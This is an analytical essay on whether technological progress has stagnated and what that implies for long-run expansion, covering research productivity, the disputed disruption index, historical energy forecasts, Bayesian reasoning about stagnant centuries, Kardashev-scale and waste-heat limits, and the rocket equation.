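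The most relevant figure in the bureau's release for the material basis is output per hour in American manufacturing, which has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019 and grew by 0.1 per cent a year in the twelve years before. This supports Thiel's complaint about the world of atoms better than any anecdote about kitchens or razors. But it covers only one country, and American factories no longer make most of the world's steel, batteries or solar panels. The price of panels shows that manufacturing technology elsewhere was improving fast over the same years.

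### More researchers for the same progress

Progress can also require more research without slowing. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each produces. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth of total factor productivity has drifted down, so growth per researcher has fallen about 41-fold, halving every 13 years. Even for chips, which have improved fastest of all, doubling the number of components now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yields of the main American crops kept rising at a steady rate while research on them multiplied.

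If this is right, the steady rates that Smil, and Koh and Magee, found depended on a growing number of researchers. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so the rates would eventually fall unless something other than people did the research. AI has made that possibility much less remote.

How far output per researcher has fallen depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and his colleagues measure it in percentages, so a 1 per cent improvement to a modern turbine counts the same as a 1 per cent improvement to Newcomen's engine, although it is far larger in absolute terms. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues that productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. By his measure, output per researcher has still fallen, because 23 times as many people produce about the same yearly gain, but the fall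 is about half as steep.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Corbet supports his idea of a plateau partly with research on papers and patents. The central study is by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who reported in *Nature* in 2023 that both had become much less disruptive. They analysed 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010.

Their measure, the CD index, relies on citations. If a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it and ignore the papers it built on. If it only adds to earlier work, they should cite both. Let F be the number of later papers that cite only the new one, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

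CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to +1. A paper with F = 7, B = 3 and R = 10 scores 0.2. Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell by more than 90 per cent.

When an entry has no references, B and R are zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in the plotting software had kept 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1 off the published charts, although the averages included them. In the databases they could check, most of these entries had no references. They then looked up random samples of the original documents and found that 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did have references, which the databases had missed. Older records have more of these gaps, and once the researchers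 allowed for them, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a worse database. They found that a fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and that the entries without references included obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides. When they removed every entry without references from the critics' data, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In the critics' statistical model, the fall was nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize.

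*Nature* published both the criticism and the reply in August 2026. The criticism now has a milder title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to the critics' university (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026). Two months later, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but that a compromise might be emerging.

The reply makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to missing references, but other doubts remain. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) cite seven papers that challenge the index or its use. In one of them, Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder attribute 88 per cent of the decline for patents to another omission: Park's group left out all references to patents older than 1976, so a patent from 1980 seemed to build on almost nothing. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*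 (2026) argues that the index sorts papers by citation habits rather than by their content. Authors now cite far more papers than they did in 1945, and a longer list of references makes R larger and pushes the score towards zero, whatever the paper discovered.

Even taken at face value, the finding by Park's group gives little support to a plateau. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), the group found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same, while their share fell because the total grew. This resembles the result of Bloom and his colleagues, in that far more research produced about as many breakthroughs, and a steady supply of breakthroughs is no reason to expect them to end.

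### The case against stagnation

In 2016 the blog Nintil used engineering data to argue that technology had not stagnated around 1970. If it had, charts of what machines can do should bend at about that date. Nintil collected dozens of these charts, including Koh and Magee's and Lienhard's, and found no common bend. The speed of military aircraft had levelled off and new drugs were costing more to develop, but solar cells were getting cheaper, cars and airliners were using less fuel, and trains were getting faster. Progress in a given technology tends to follow a constant law until it reaches a limit, and then people switch to another technology.

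Engineering can progress steadily while the economy grows slowly. One of Nintil's readers suggested that as an economy becomes more varied, each invention affects a smaller part of it, even if inventors are as good as ever. Suppose that farming was 60 per cent of an eighteenth-century economy and grain was 60 per cent of farming. A 5 per cent improvement in growing grain would then have raised the productivity of the whole economy by 1.8 per cent. Health care, perhaps the largest industry today, is about a tenth of the economy, so a 5 per cent improvement across all of it would add only 0.5 per cent.

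Nintil's charts are good evidence that machines kept improving after 1970, and stronger evidence that they kept improving after 1925. They do not address Crawford's complaint that fewer fields are being transformed at once, and Nintil's blogger conceded that they cannot show whether radical inventions have become rarer. The charts are also biased, because researchers can draw a long curve only for a machine that people kept building and improving. Breeder reactors and supersonic airliners have no such curve because people mostly gave up on them, and abandoned technologies like these are the stagnationists' best examples.

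## What one slow century says about later ones

Forecasters once expected breeder reactors and supersonic airliners to become common, and neither did. Projecting one slow century onto later ones is also a forecast and could fail in the same way.

### What people expected of energy

In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane published predictions he had read to a Cambridge society in February 1923. He assumed that coal and oil would run out within centuries. Because water power was too scarce and too unevenly spread to replace them, he expected people to turn to wind and sunlight, and thought storage was the only real difficulty. He imagined that in four hundred years rows of metal windmills would cover England and feed high-voltage mains. Surplus power on windy days would split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which power stations would store as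 liquids in underground tanks and recombine on calm days. He doubted that radioactivity would become a source of commercial power.

Wind supplied about 30 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2024, three centuries before the date Haldane gave for wind power, although gas plants cover most of the calm days instead of the hydrogen tanks he expected. He also predicted that light would cost about a fiftieth as much in fifty years. This nearly came true in the United States, at least for people who used fluorescent tubes. Household electricity there cost between a seventh and an eighth as much in real terms in 1973 as in 1923, and a tube gave about six times as much light per watt as a 1923 bulb.

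Lord Birkenhead, in *The World in 2030* (1930), was much bolder. A lawyer and former cabinet minister, he reported that, according to the best scientific opinion, physicists would supply limitless cheap power from the atom before 2030. Coal mining would end, and a 600-horsepower engine would run for a thousand hours on a tank of fuel no larger than a fountain pen. He also mentioned a rival view that the world would turn to wind or tidal power instead. He expected aluminium to become cheaper than pig iron was in 1930, but in 2025 it cost about eight times that price, after inflation.

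Winston Churchill's essay *Fifty Years Hence* (1931) made the same forecast about atomic energy. It used several of the same images, including the fountain pen and moving Ireland into the Atlantic, so the two can't count as independent opinions. Churchill was certain that progress would speed up, and thought scientists lacked only a way to set off the release of atomic energy.

Churchill and Birkenhead had the physics right. Churchill had in mind the fusion of hydrogen into helium, which turns 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. A pound of water contains 51 grams of hydrogen, so fusing it would release about 3.2 × 10¹³ joules, or 12 million horsepower-hours, which is close to Birkenhead's figure of ten million.

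Churchill had expected fusion, but the new source was fission, which Hahn and Strassmann discovered in 1938, seven years after his forecast. The first reactor ran in 1942. By 1981, when Churchill's fifty years were up, nuclear stations produced a little under a tenth of the world's electricity. Nobody has yet drawn useful power from fusion, and coal use reached a record in 2025. Churchill correctly predicted a new source of energy but overestimated how much it would change.

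Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite mistake. At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, he warned against looking for power in the transformation of atoms. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called that expectation "the merest moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) argues that the remark was reasonable because Rutherford was discussing beams of protons. A proton that split a lithium nucleus released over thirty times the energy it carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus.

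Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. The physicist Leo Szilard read an account of the speech in *The Times* and realised that autumn that neutrons might set off a chain reaction. Rutherford had told the meeting that the neutron would be a powerful tool for research. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction cites, thinks that Rutherford understood the prospect and deliberately played it down because he feared a new weapon. If Jenkin is right, the remark is poor evidence about experts' foresight. Otherwise, it shows that an expert can judge every known method correctly and still be wrong about the next ten years.

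Some forecasts that little would change have also failed. Haldane made fun of G. K. Chesterton's novel *The Napoleon of Notting Hill* (1904), in which London still uses horse-drawn cabs after a hundred years because invention has ceased. Haldane noted that a cab of that kind was in a museum within six years. In 1903, a *New York Times* editorial predicted that flying machines were at least a million years away, and the Wright brothers flew that December.

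### The forecasts of the 1970s

Promoters of nuclear energy predicted in the early 1970s that by 2000 fission would produce all American electricity and breeder reactors would be replacing the first generation of reactors, according to *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion* (Smil 2008). In 2008 coal still produced half of the country's electricity and nuclear power a fifth. Smil blames such errors on a failure to notice how slowly energy systems change. Oil took about 50 years from its first commercial production to reach 10 per cent of the world's energy supply, and another 30 to reach about 25 per cent.

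Official forecasts were only slightly more moderate than the promoters'. *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977), prepared at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, drew on a range of published projections. The table compares its forecast with what American power stations produced in 2000.

| Source | Forecast for 2000 (TWh) | Actual, 2000 (TWh) |
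|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 4,160 | 754 |
| Coal | 1,370 | 1,966 |
| Hydroelectric | 409 | 276 |
| Natural gas | 87 (gas turbines only) | 601 |
| Geothermal | 87 | 14 |
| Solar | 87 | under 1 |
| Total | 6,200 | about 3,800 |

Lane expected nuclear power to supply about two-thirds of the total, and forecast five and a half times its actual output. About a third of that error came from overestimating American demand for electricity. The rest came from utilities building other kinds of plant. Lane assumed they would stop burning oil and gas under boilers by 2000, and left out wind. Wind now produces more American electricity than dams do. Solar power reached the forecast level in about 2018, eighteen years late.

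The projections that Lane collected for nuclear heat in 2000 ranged from 3 to 94 quads, and the true figure was about 8. (A quad is about 1.06 exajoules.) Two scenarios from the Ford Foundation, at 3 and 11 quads, came closest, and one of those assumed a determined effort to use energy more efficiently. Every other projection for that year was 35 quads or more. Forecasters had mostly extended the growth of the 1960s, and few allowed for an oil crisis, slower growth in demand or rising construction costs. They were also far too confident. The thirtyfold spread should have been a warning, and Lane remarked that it was too wide for a consensus.

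These errors nearly all concern speed and scale. Fission, solar cells and wind turbines all work and are in use. A 1923 forecast that humanity would learn to release nuclear energy, with no date or price attached, would have been right.

### Hall's check of past predictions

Hall presents evidence that predictions of energy-intensive technologies fail most often. This matters for long-run forecasts because interstellar travel needs more energy than anything else people predict. According to aarwitz (2022), in *Book Review*, Hall listed 28 technologies that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had expected by about now, including pocket telephones, orbital space stations, nuclear rockets, fusion power, and travel at 1,000 miles per hour for a cent a mile. Hall then compared how far each had come true with how much energy it requires. *How is progress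 correlated with energy intensity?* quotes Hall's conclusion that a technology's shortfall is "strongly correlated with its energy intensity".

Most of the 28 have not arrived. The failures are concentrated in transport and space, while pocket phones and a global library came roughly on time. Wang, in *Technological predictions*, found a similar pattern in a different set of forecasts, made between 1903 and 1970. Communications advanced further than most futurists had imagined, and many of the failed predictions would have been more likely to come true if energy had become very cheap.

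Hall's check has several weaknesses. Three novelists are a small sample, and they shared an interest in rockets. Deciding how far a space station fulfils a prediction of Clarke's takes judgement, and the person judging already had a theory. The 28 cases are also not independent, since one cause, such as the high cost of reaching orbit, can make half a dozen predictions fail. And some predictions failed for reasons unrelated to energy supply. For example, the writers expected gravity control by 2050, but no known physics offers a way to achieve it.

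The most serious problem with Hall's argument is that machines that use a lot of energy also face other obstacles. They usually move something heavy at high speed, so they are dangerous, attract regulation and cost a great deal to test. In a review of Hall's book, Jake Seliger (2020) suggests that flying cars failed because flying is hard, takes a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong. Koh and Magee's account of modularity predicts the same pattern for another reason, which is that engineers can improve low-power devices one part at a time. Hall's correlation would therefore appear even if energy had stayed cheap.

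According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Hall argues that regulation held back nuclear power, which stopped the growth of energy use, which caused the stagnation. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars* finds the last step plausible, because computing was the one revolution of the past fifty years and the only one that 1970s power supplies could support. The economist Robin Hanson agrees with Hall in Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, and estimates that Americans would now use about 30 times as much energy per person if the old trend had continued. His estimate is about ten times too high, because it applies the Henry Adams curve's full growth of 7 per cent a year to energy use per person, although much of that growth came from population and better machines.

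The check is fair evidence that energy-hungry technology falls short of what people expect of it within fifty years, but it isn't evidence about whether the technology would still fall short over five thousand. If Hall is right about the cause, the obstacle is political, and political obstacles change faster than physical ones.

### Three readings of history

How much a slow century should change anyone's expectations depends on what pattern it belongs to, and there are at least three candidates.

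Smil's dating of the great change to 1867–1914 suggests a single burst of progress, with slower progress before and after. Physics gives this reading some support. Electromagnetic forces govern nearly everything people do with ordinary matter, from chemistry to motors, and the theory of them that James Clerk Maxwell published in the 1860s can be discovered only once. Since then physicists have found only one other force that yields energy on a useful scale, the one that holds nuclei together. But a single case doesn't show whether such bursts are rare or unrepeatable.

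Others see **steady exponential growth**, which fits Nintil's charts and Hall's view of history up to 1970. On this reading, growth comes from a succession of machines, and one century without a new principle is unremarkable as long as the total keeps rising. World energy use has risen tenfold since 1925, or 2.3 per cent a year. Growth can't stay at that rate for long, because humanity would need the entire output of the Sun in about 1,300 years.

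In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson proposed that growth speeds up in rare jumps. He assembled estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that three periods of steady growth, which he calls modes, fit them well. Output doubled about every 230,000 years while people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial age. Each mode was around a hundred times faster than the one before, and output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each before the next took over. Hanson said this pattern weakly suggests that another mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days or weeks.

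Growth is steady within each of Hanson's modes, so a century without a jump is to be expected. A farmer in the year 1000 could look back on thousands of years without a change of mode, but would have been wrong to expect that to continue forever. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, and earlier modes ended after about that much growth.

Hanson's pattern rests on only two jumps, which is too few to establish a regularity. His figures for output before about 1800 are mostly guesses based on population. They also measure the whole economy rather than energy, although both jumps did involve energy, since farming directed sunlight into crops and industry began to burn coal in engines. The pattern is still a good reason not to treat the last century as typical of all later ones, but it gives little support for expecting a jump at a particular date.

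### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much a century without change should count. Suppose that fundamental changes in energy or materials arrive at random, with an average of λ per century. The chance that t centuries pass without one is then

e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. Take three hypotheses and give each the same probability, 33 per cent, before looking at the evidence:

- **Fast:** changes come once a century on average (λ = 1).
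- **Slow:** they come once in ten centuries (λ = 0.1).
- **Ceiling:** there will never be another, because physics allows none (λ = 0).

Suppose a century passes with no change. The chance of that is 37 per cent if the fast hypothesis is true, 90 per cent if the slow one is, and 100 per cent if there is a ceiling. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of such a century under that hypothesis, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. The products are 0.123, 0.302 and 0.333, which total 0.758. Dividing each by that total gives updated probabilities of 16 per cent for the fast hypothesis, 40 per cent for the slow one and 44 per cent for a ceiling.

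| | Fast | Slow | Ceiling | Chance of a change in the next 100 years | Chance of a change in the next 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 24% | 67% |
| After one empty century | 16% | 40% | 44% | 14% | 56% |
| After two | 7% | 42% | 51% | 8% | 49% |
| After ten | under 0.01% | 27% | 73% | 3% | 27% |

A century without a change mainly lowers the probability of the fast hypothesis, and most of that lost probability goes to the ceiling hypothesis. The chance of a change in the next century falls by about two-fifths, but the chance of a change in the next 10,000 years falls by only about a sixth. The long-run chance falls less because even a slow rate makes a change almost certain over 10,000 years. If changes come once every ten centuries on average, the chance of at least one in that time is 99.995 per cent.

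A century without change is only weak evidence for a ceiling rather than the slow hypothesis. Someone who began with these beliefs would have to see no change for about 2,200 years to become 90 per cent sure of a ceiling.

How much one empty century raises the probability of a ceiling depends on the starting probabilities. A person who gave the ceiling only 10 per cent at first, and split the rest evenly between the fast and slow hypotheses, would raise it to 15 per cent. With even odds between fast and ceiling, and the slow hypothesis ruled out, the ceiling rises from 50 to 73 per cent. The argument from stagnation works well only on someone who had ruled out the slow hypothesis, and much of the force of the stagnationists' case for a limited future comes from overlooking it.

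### A slow rate and a ceiling

Suppose that reaching the stars needs some technology to become a million times better or cheaper. If it improves by 2 per cent a year, that takes about 700 years. At 0.2 per cent, a rate Smil would call dismal, it takes about 7,000. The difference is enormous for anyone alive now, but the Earth should stay habitable for at least several hundred million years, and a delay of 6,300 years is less than a thousandth of one per cent of a billion years. However, if the technology could improve at most a hundredfold, it would never improve a millionfold, no matter how much time passed.

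The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if what matters is the total amount of good life over the whole future, lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who think future lives matter less than present ones will reject the premise. But whatever people value, slow progress only delays developments, and it would take a ceiling on progress to prevent them.

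In an intermediate case, the rate of change keeps falling. Suppose changes come once in ten centuries at first, but the rate drops by a tenth every century. The expected number of changes in the whole future is then only one, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If the rate halves every century, the chance is 18 per cent. A rate that falls quickly enough therefore limits progress much as a ceiling would, even if physics sets none. This matters because several explanations for slow progress, including Bloom's finding that ideas take more and more researchers, imply a falling rate.

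### The century was not empty

The calculation assumed that the century had no fundamental change, which is the assumption most favourable to the stagnationists. Its result also depends on how strictly we define fundamental change, because a stricter definition makes such changes rarer and a century without one less surprising.

By the strict definition, a change means a new source of primary energy. According to Smil, the earliest civilisations knew every source except fission, so there has been one change in about five thousand years, or 0.02 a century. At that rate, the chance of a century without a change is 98 per cent, so observing one would be almost no evidence about later centuries. Fission was discovered in 1938, so by this definition the last century was the most eventful on record.

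Under a looser definition, such changes are common enough that a century without one would be surprising, but the last century then has several. Counting fission and the silicon solar cell gives two. Two changes in a century are about 41 times as likely if changes come once a century as if they come once every ten centuries, which is strong evidence for the faster rate. The two changes also rule out any ceiling that took effect in 1925.

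A stagnationist can answer that technology reached its ceiling later, perhaps after 1954, and that nothing comparable to the solar cell has appeared since. This is the better version of the complaint, and Murphy makes it with a slightly later date. It leaves 72 years without a change instead of a hundred. If we again start with three equally likely hypotheses, those 72 years lower the probability of a change in the next 10,000 years from 67 to 59 per cent. Equal starting probabilities favour the stagnationist, because they ignore the two changes just before this period.

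### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom has also proposed a general reason to expect that slow progress will eventually produce the capabilities that faster progress would have produced sooner. His technological completion conjecture is that, if research and development do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as sending an object to another star, rather than particular devices, because if one design fails, another may work.

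History gives the conjecture some support. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, and in modern times separate inventors have often arrived at the same device within a few years of each other. This suggests that invention depends more on what is possible and within reach of existing knowledge than on who looks for it. The conjecture also explains why dates are so much harder to predict than capabilities. Haldane's windmills needed no new principle, only cheap enough machinery, which somebody was bound to build once it was profitable.

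Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with a ceiling, because it covers only technologies that are possible. If physics allows little beyond present energy technology, a civilisation could develop every possible technology and still end up close to where we are. Corbet's plateau, in which civilisations stall for lack of any further great discovery, is also consistent with the conjecture. Whether we are near a ceiling therefore depends on physics, and in particular on how much the known energy sources could do.

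Research may also not continue. Societies can lose interest in it, forbid it or forget how to do things, and capabilities can lapse. No supersonic airliner has carried passengers across the Atlantic since 2003. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom compared four long-run outcomes: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau, and a change to a far more capable civilisation. He argued that a plateau becomes less likely the longer the period considered, because a civilisation would have to avoid both disaster and breakthrough in every century. This is the same reasoning as in the worked example, with extinction added.

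### MacAskill on stagnation

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill takes the condition more seriously than Bostrom does. He thinks research could dwindle without anyone choosing to stop it, and that the resulting stagnation could last a very long time.

MacAskill argues that past discoveries make later ones harder, so steady progress needs more and more researchers. But people have fewer children as countries grow richer, and in most rich countries each generation is already smaller than the last. Once world population falls, he argues, the number of researchers must eventually fall too. He compares this to a world in which all new technology came from Switzerland, and progress would be very slow however good the laboratories were (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*).

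The mathematics comes from the economist Charles Jones, and a simple version shows why the effect is so strong. Let technology at first improve at a rate g, let the number of researchers shrink at a rate η, and let β measure how fast discoveries get harder. A shrinking workforce can do only a limited amount of research in all of future time. If it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the total is about a hundred times this year's effort. So technology can improve only by a limited factor, which is

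(1 + βg / η)^(1/β)

Bloom and his colleagues put β at about 3 for the American economy. If technology now improves by 1 per cent a year and the number of researchers shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, technology would level off at about 1.9 times its present level (the cube root of 7). The slowdown in growth would be enough to create this ceiling, even if the laws of physics allowed further progress.

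MacAskill also thinks stagnation would be dangerous. Humanity already has nuclear weapons and may soon have engineered diseases, but lacks reliable defences against them. He compares it to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if he stays still. If changes that would make the world safe come at a rate λ per century and fatal disasters at a rate h, the chance that safety comes first is λ / (λ + h). With a 1 per cent risk of disaster each century, safety comes first 91 per cent of the time even at the slow rate of one change in ten centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total risk this century at one in six. If that risk persisted, safety would come first 85 per cent of the time at the fast rate of one change per century, but only 35 per cent of the time at the slow rate.

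A slow rate can therefore reduce the chance of ever reaching the stars only by leaving more time for a disaster to happen first. The formula assumes that new technology makes the world safer, which is far from obvious, since fission, the last century's one new source of energy, also led to nuclear weapons.

The political philosopher Eric Schliesser objects, among other things, that MacAskill treats Jones's model as a forecast. This is a fair reading of Jones, who wrote that the results were "not a forecast" and listed ways they could fail: machines might produce ideas, mortality might fall to nearly nothing, or groups with many children might come to dominate. The objection weakens any confident claim that stagnation is coming, but MacAskill needs only a substantial chance of it, and a model of how it could happen is enough to support that.

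Schliesser also complains that neither Jones nor MacAskill considers what would happen if most of the world were as well educated as Switzerland. Only about one person in 900 lives in Switzerland, so the reserve of unused talent is very large. Schliesser suggests that economists leave this talent out because in their models it gives a single boost rather than permanent growth. In the formula above, multiplying the number of researchers by ten would raise the factor from 1.9 to 3.9. That large gain would postpone the limit for a long time but not remove it.

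Schliesser wrongly calls Jones's model a dressed-up version of the standard growth model by Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, in which technology improves at a given rate set outside the economy. In Jones's model people have to produce the improvements, which is why population matters. But Schliesser's worry about long-range use applies to either model, because a small error in the assumed rates becomes very large over thousands of years. In the example, technology stops improving at 1.9 times its present level only if the population shrinks forever. If the population levels off, research never ends, and technology keeps improving without limit, though ever more slowly.

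Schliesser thinks MacAskill neglects institutions, which can change how many people do research and what they work on. He adds that even if we knew exactly what caused the scientific and industrial revolutions, a future leap could have different causes. This second objection applies to stagnationists of every kind. The discovery of uranium fission did not depend on the work of the steam engineers of 1900, and no one could have foreseen it from even a complete record of their progress.

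## How far a civilisation could spread with known energy technology

We can calculate how far a civilisation could spread without another discovery on the scale of fission, even though we cannot forecast such a discovery. The distance depends on how much power the civilisation could use and how fast it could travel.

### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed his three types in 1964. He put Type I at about 4 trillion watts, close to what humanity then used, so by his own definition we passed it long ago. Most later writers use Carl Sagan's continuous version,

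K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power use in watts, so the rating rises by 0.1 each time power use grows tenfold.

The world used 600 exajoules of traded energy in 2025, an average of 19 trillion watts, which gives a K of 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. In 1925 people used about 2 trillion watts, including firewood, which gives 0.63. Because the scale is logarithmic, a tenfold increase in energy use over the century raised K by 0.1.

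If power use grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches a target after ln(P_target / P_now) / ln(1 + g) years. From 19 trillion watts, the times are:

| Growth a year | To 10¹⁶ W (Type I) | To 10²⁶ W (Type II) | To 10³⁶ W (Type III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 630 years | about 2,940 years | about 5,260 years |
| 2% | about 315 years | about 1,480 years | about 2,640 years |

Kardashev made the same calculation assuming growth of 1 per cent a year. He expected people to use as much power as the Sun emits after 3,200 years, and as much as 100 billion stars emit after 5,800 years. He saw no reason for growth to slow much. But the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even at the speed of light a civilisation could reach only about a hundredth of its disc in 5,800 years.

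Geometry limits growth long before that. If a civilisation spreads outwards at a constant speed, after t years the volume it occupies grows by a fraction 3/t a year, whatever the speed. That is 1 per cent a year after three centuries and 0.1 per cent after three thousand years. Once a civilisation uses the full output of each star it reaches, its energy use can't grow faster than this.

### Waste heat and the output of stars

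Energy use on a planet reaches a limit earlier, because nearly all the energy ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface today, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat is negligible now, but it grows in proportion to energy use, even without fossil fuels.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and sheds the same amount as infrared radiation, which rises with the fourth power of temperature. Extra heat Q therefore warms a surface at 288 K by

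ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Type I power use, spread over the whole Earth, is 20 watts per square metre, which the formula converts to a warming of nearly 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which rapid warming of about that size could cause extinctions worldwide. At about 42 °C of warming, the planet would begin to lose its oceans to space. Power use would reach the level needed for that, about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, in about 850 years at 1 per cent annual growth or 425 years at 2 per cent.

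The paper also gives 0.85 to 0.9 as the highest Kardashev rating a civilisation could reach on an Earth-like planet without making it uninhabitable. This looks like an arithmetic error, because a rating of 0.9 would warm the Earth by only about 0.6 °C, and the paper's own equation gives a ceiling a little above 1.

Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear power does, because most of the sunlight that panels catch would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have been reflected into space, about 30 per cent of the total. A black panel that is 25 per cent efficient adds at most about 1.2 joules of heat for each joule of electricity, while a nuclear station adds about 3. Even perfect panels covering the entire Earth would raise civilisation's Kardashev rating only to 1.12.

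Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, expect a crisis sooner. They arbitrarily set the first one at one watt of waste heat per square metre, and calculate a total of 127 trillion watts, which growth of 2 per cent a year would reach in less than a century. However, they appear to have used the area of the Earth's disc. Over the whole surface, the total is 510 trillion watts, which the same growth would reach in about 165 years.

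These ceilings apply only to energy that people use on the Earth, because power stations, factories and settlements elsewhere do not warm it. Beyond the Earth a second ceiling applies, which *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (2025) calls the luminosity limit. A civilisation that runs on starlight cannot use more power than the stars in its region emit, and it will always use somewhat less because no machine is perfectly efficient.

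The paper suggests that a civilisation could pass even this limit by consuming the matter of stars. The Sun will turn less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime, whereas gas falling into a black hole can release a tenth of its mass or more as energy. The paper also speculates that certain pairs of stars, in which one draws gas from the other, could be living or technological systems that get their energy this way, but there is no evidence for this so far. The known limit is high enough for most purposes, since the Sun alone emits 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

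### Growth that stops by choice

A civilisation may stop growing well below its ceilings. To avoid just extending a trend, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) lists possible economies, political systems, societies and technologies for around the year 3000. It removes self-contradictory combinations, such as rule by one person in a society without hierarchy, and merges similar ones, leaving ten scenarios. Growth has ended in three, two have collapsed into a stable state, one swings between growth and collapse, and four are still growing. Only one grows fast enough that it could lead to expansion between the stars.

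The scenarios also treat energy use and distance separately, whereas the Kardashev scale tends to combine them. In one called "Golden Age", people work everywhere from Venus to Neptune but use only about a third more energy than today. Only "Deus Ex Machina", the fast-growing scenario, exceeds Type I. Haqq-Misra and his colleagues warn that the ten scenarios are not predictions and have no probabilities attached, so one scenario in ten exceeding Type I does not mean a 10 per cent chance of it happening. Their work does show that it is easy to describe a consistent future without much growth.

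Haqq-Misra and Baum's *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) had already argued that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species, and that slow-growing civilisations could still be highly capable. Dutil and Dumas give a human example from Tikopia, a small Pacific island whose people kept their population at about 1,300 between the years 1000 and 1800 through infanticide, abortion and a rule that only first-born sons could have children. They also gave up pigs, which ate food that people could have eaten.

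Tikopia shows that a society can hold its numbers steady for centuries, though with terrible suffering. This is little evidence about travel, because a civilisation could send something to another star without using much more energy than we do. The difficulty is getting the energy into the ship. A ship of 1,000 tonnes moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, about nine months of present world energy use. At a hundredth of the speed of light, it has less than three days' worth.

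### The rocket equation

A rocket in empty space has nothing to push against, so it throws part of its own mass backwards. Every kilogram of exhaust pushes the rest of the ship forwards, and the ship gets lighter as it burns fuel, so later kilograms speed it up more than earlier ones. Adding up all these pushes gives the rocket equation:

Δv = v_e × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, v_e is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the ship with its fuel and m₁ is the mass without it. Rearranging the equation gives the mass ratio, m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / v_e). Doubling the ship's speed squares the mass ratio it needs, and stopping at the destination squares it again, so high speeds require fast exhaust.

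When a rocket heats a gas and expands it through a nozzle, the exhaust speed is proportional to √(T / m), where T is the temperature of the gas and m the mass of its molecules, according to a NASA text on nuclear rockets. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, and the chemical energy of the fuel sets this limit, according to another NASA document. Engineers usually state exhaust speed as a "specific impulse" in seconds, which is multiplied by 9.81 to get metres per second. The Department of Energy gives a specific impulse of 450 seconds for hydrogen and oxygen, and an initial target of 900 seconds for an engine in which a reactor heats hydrogen.

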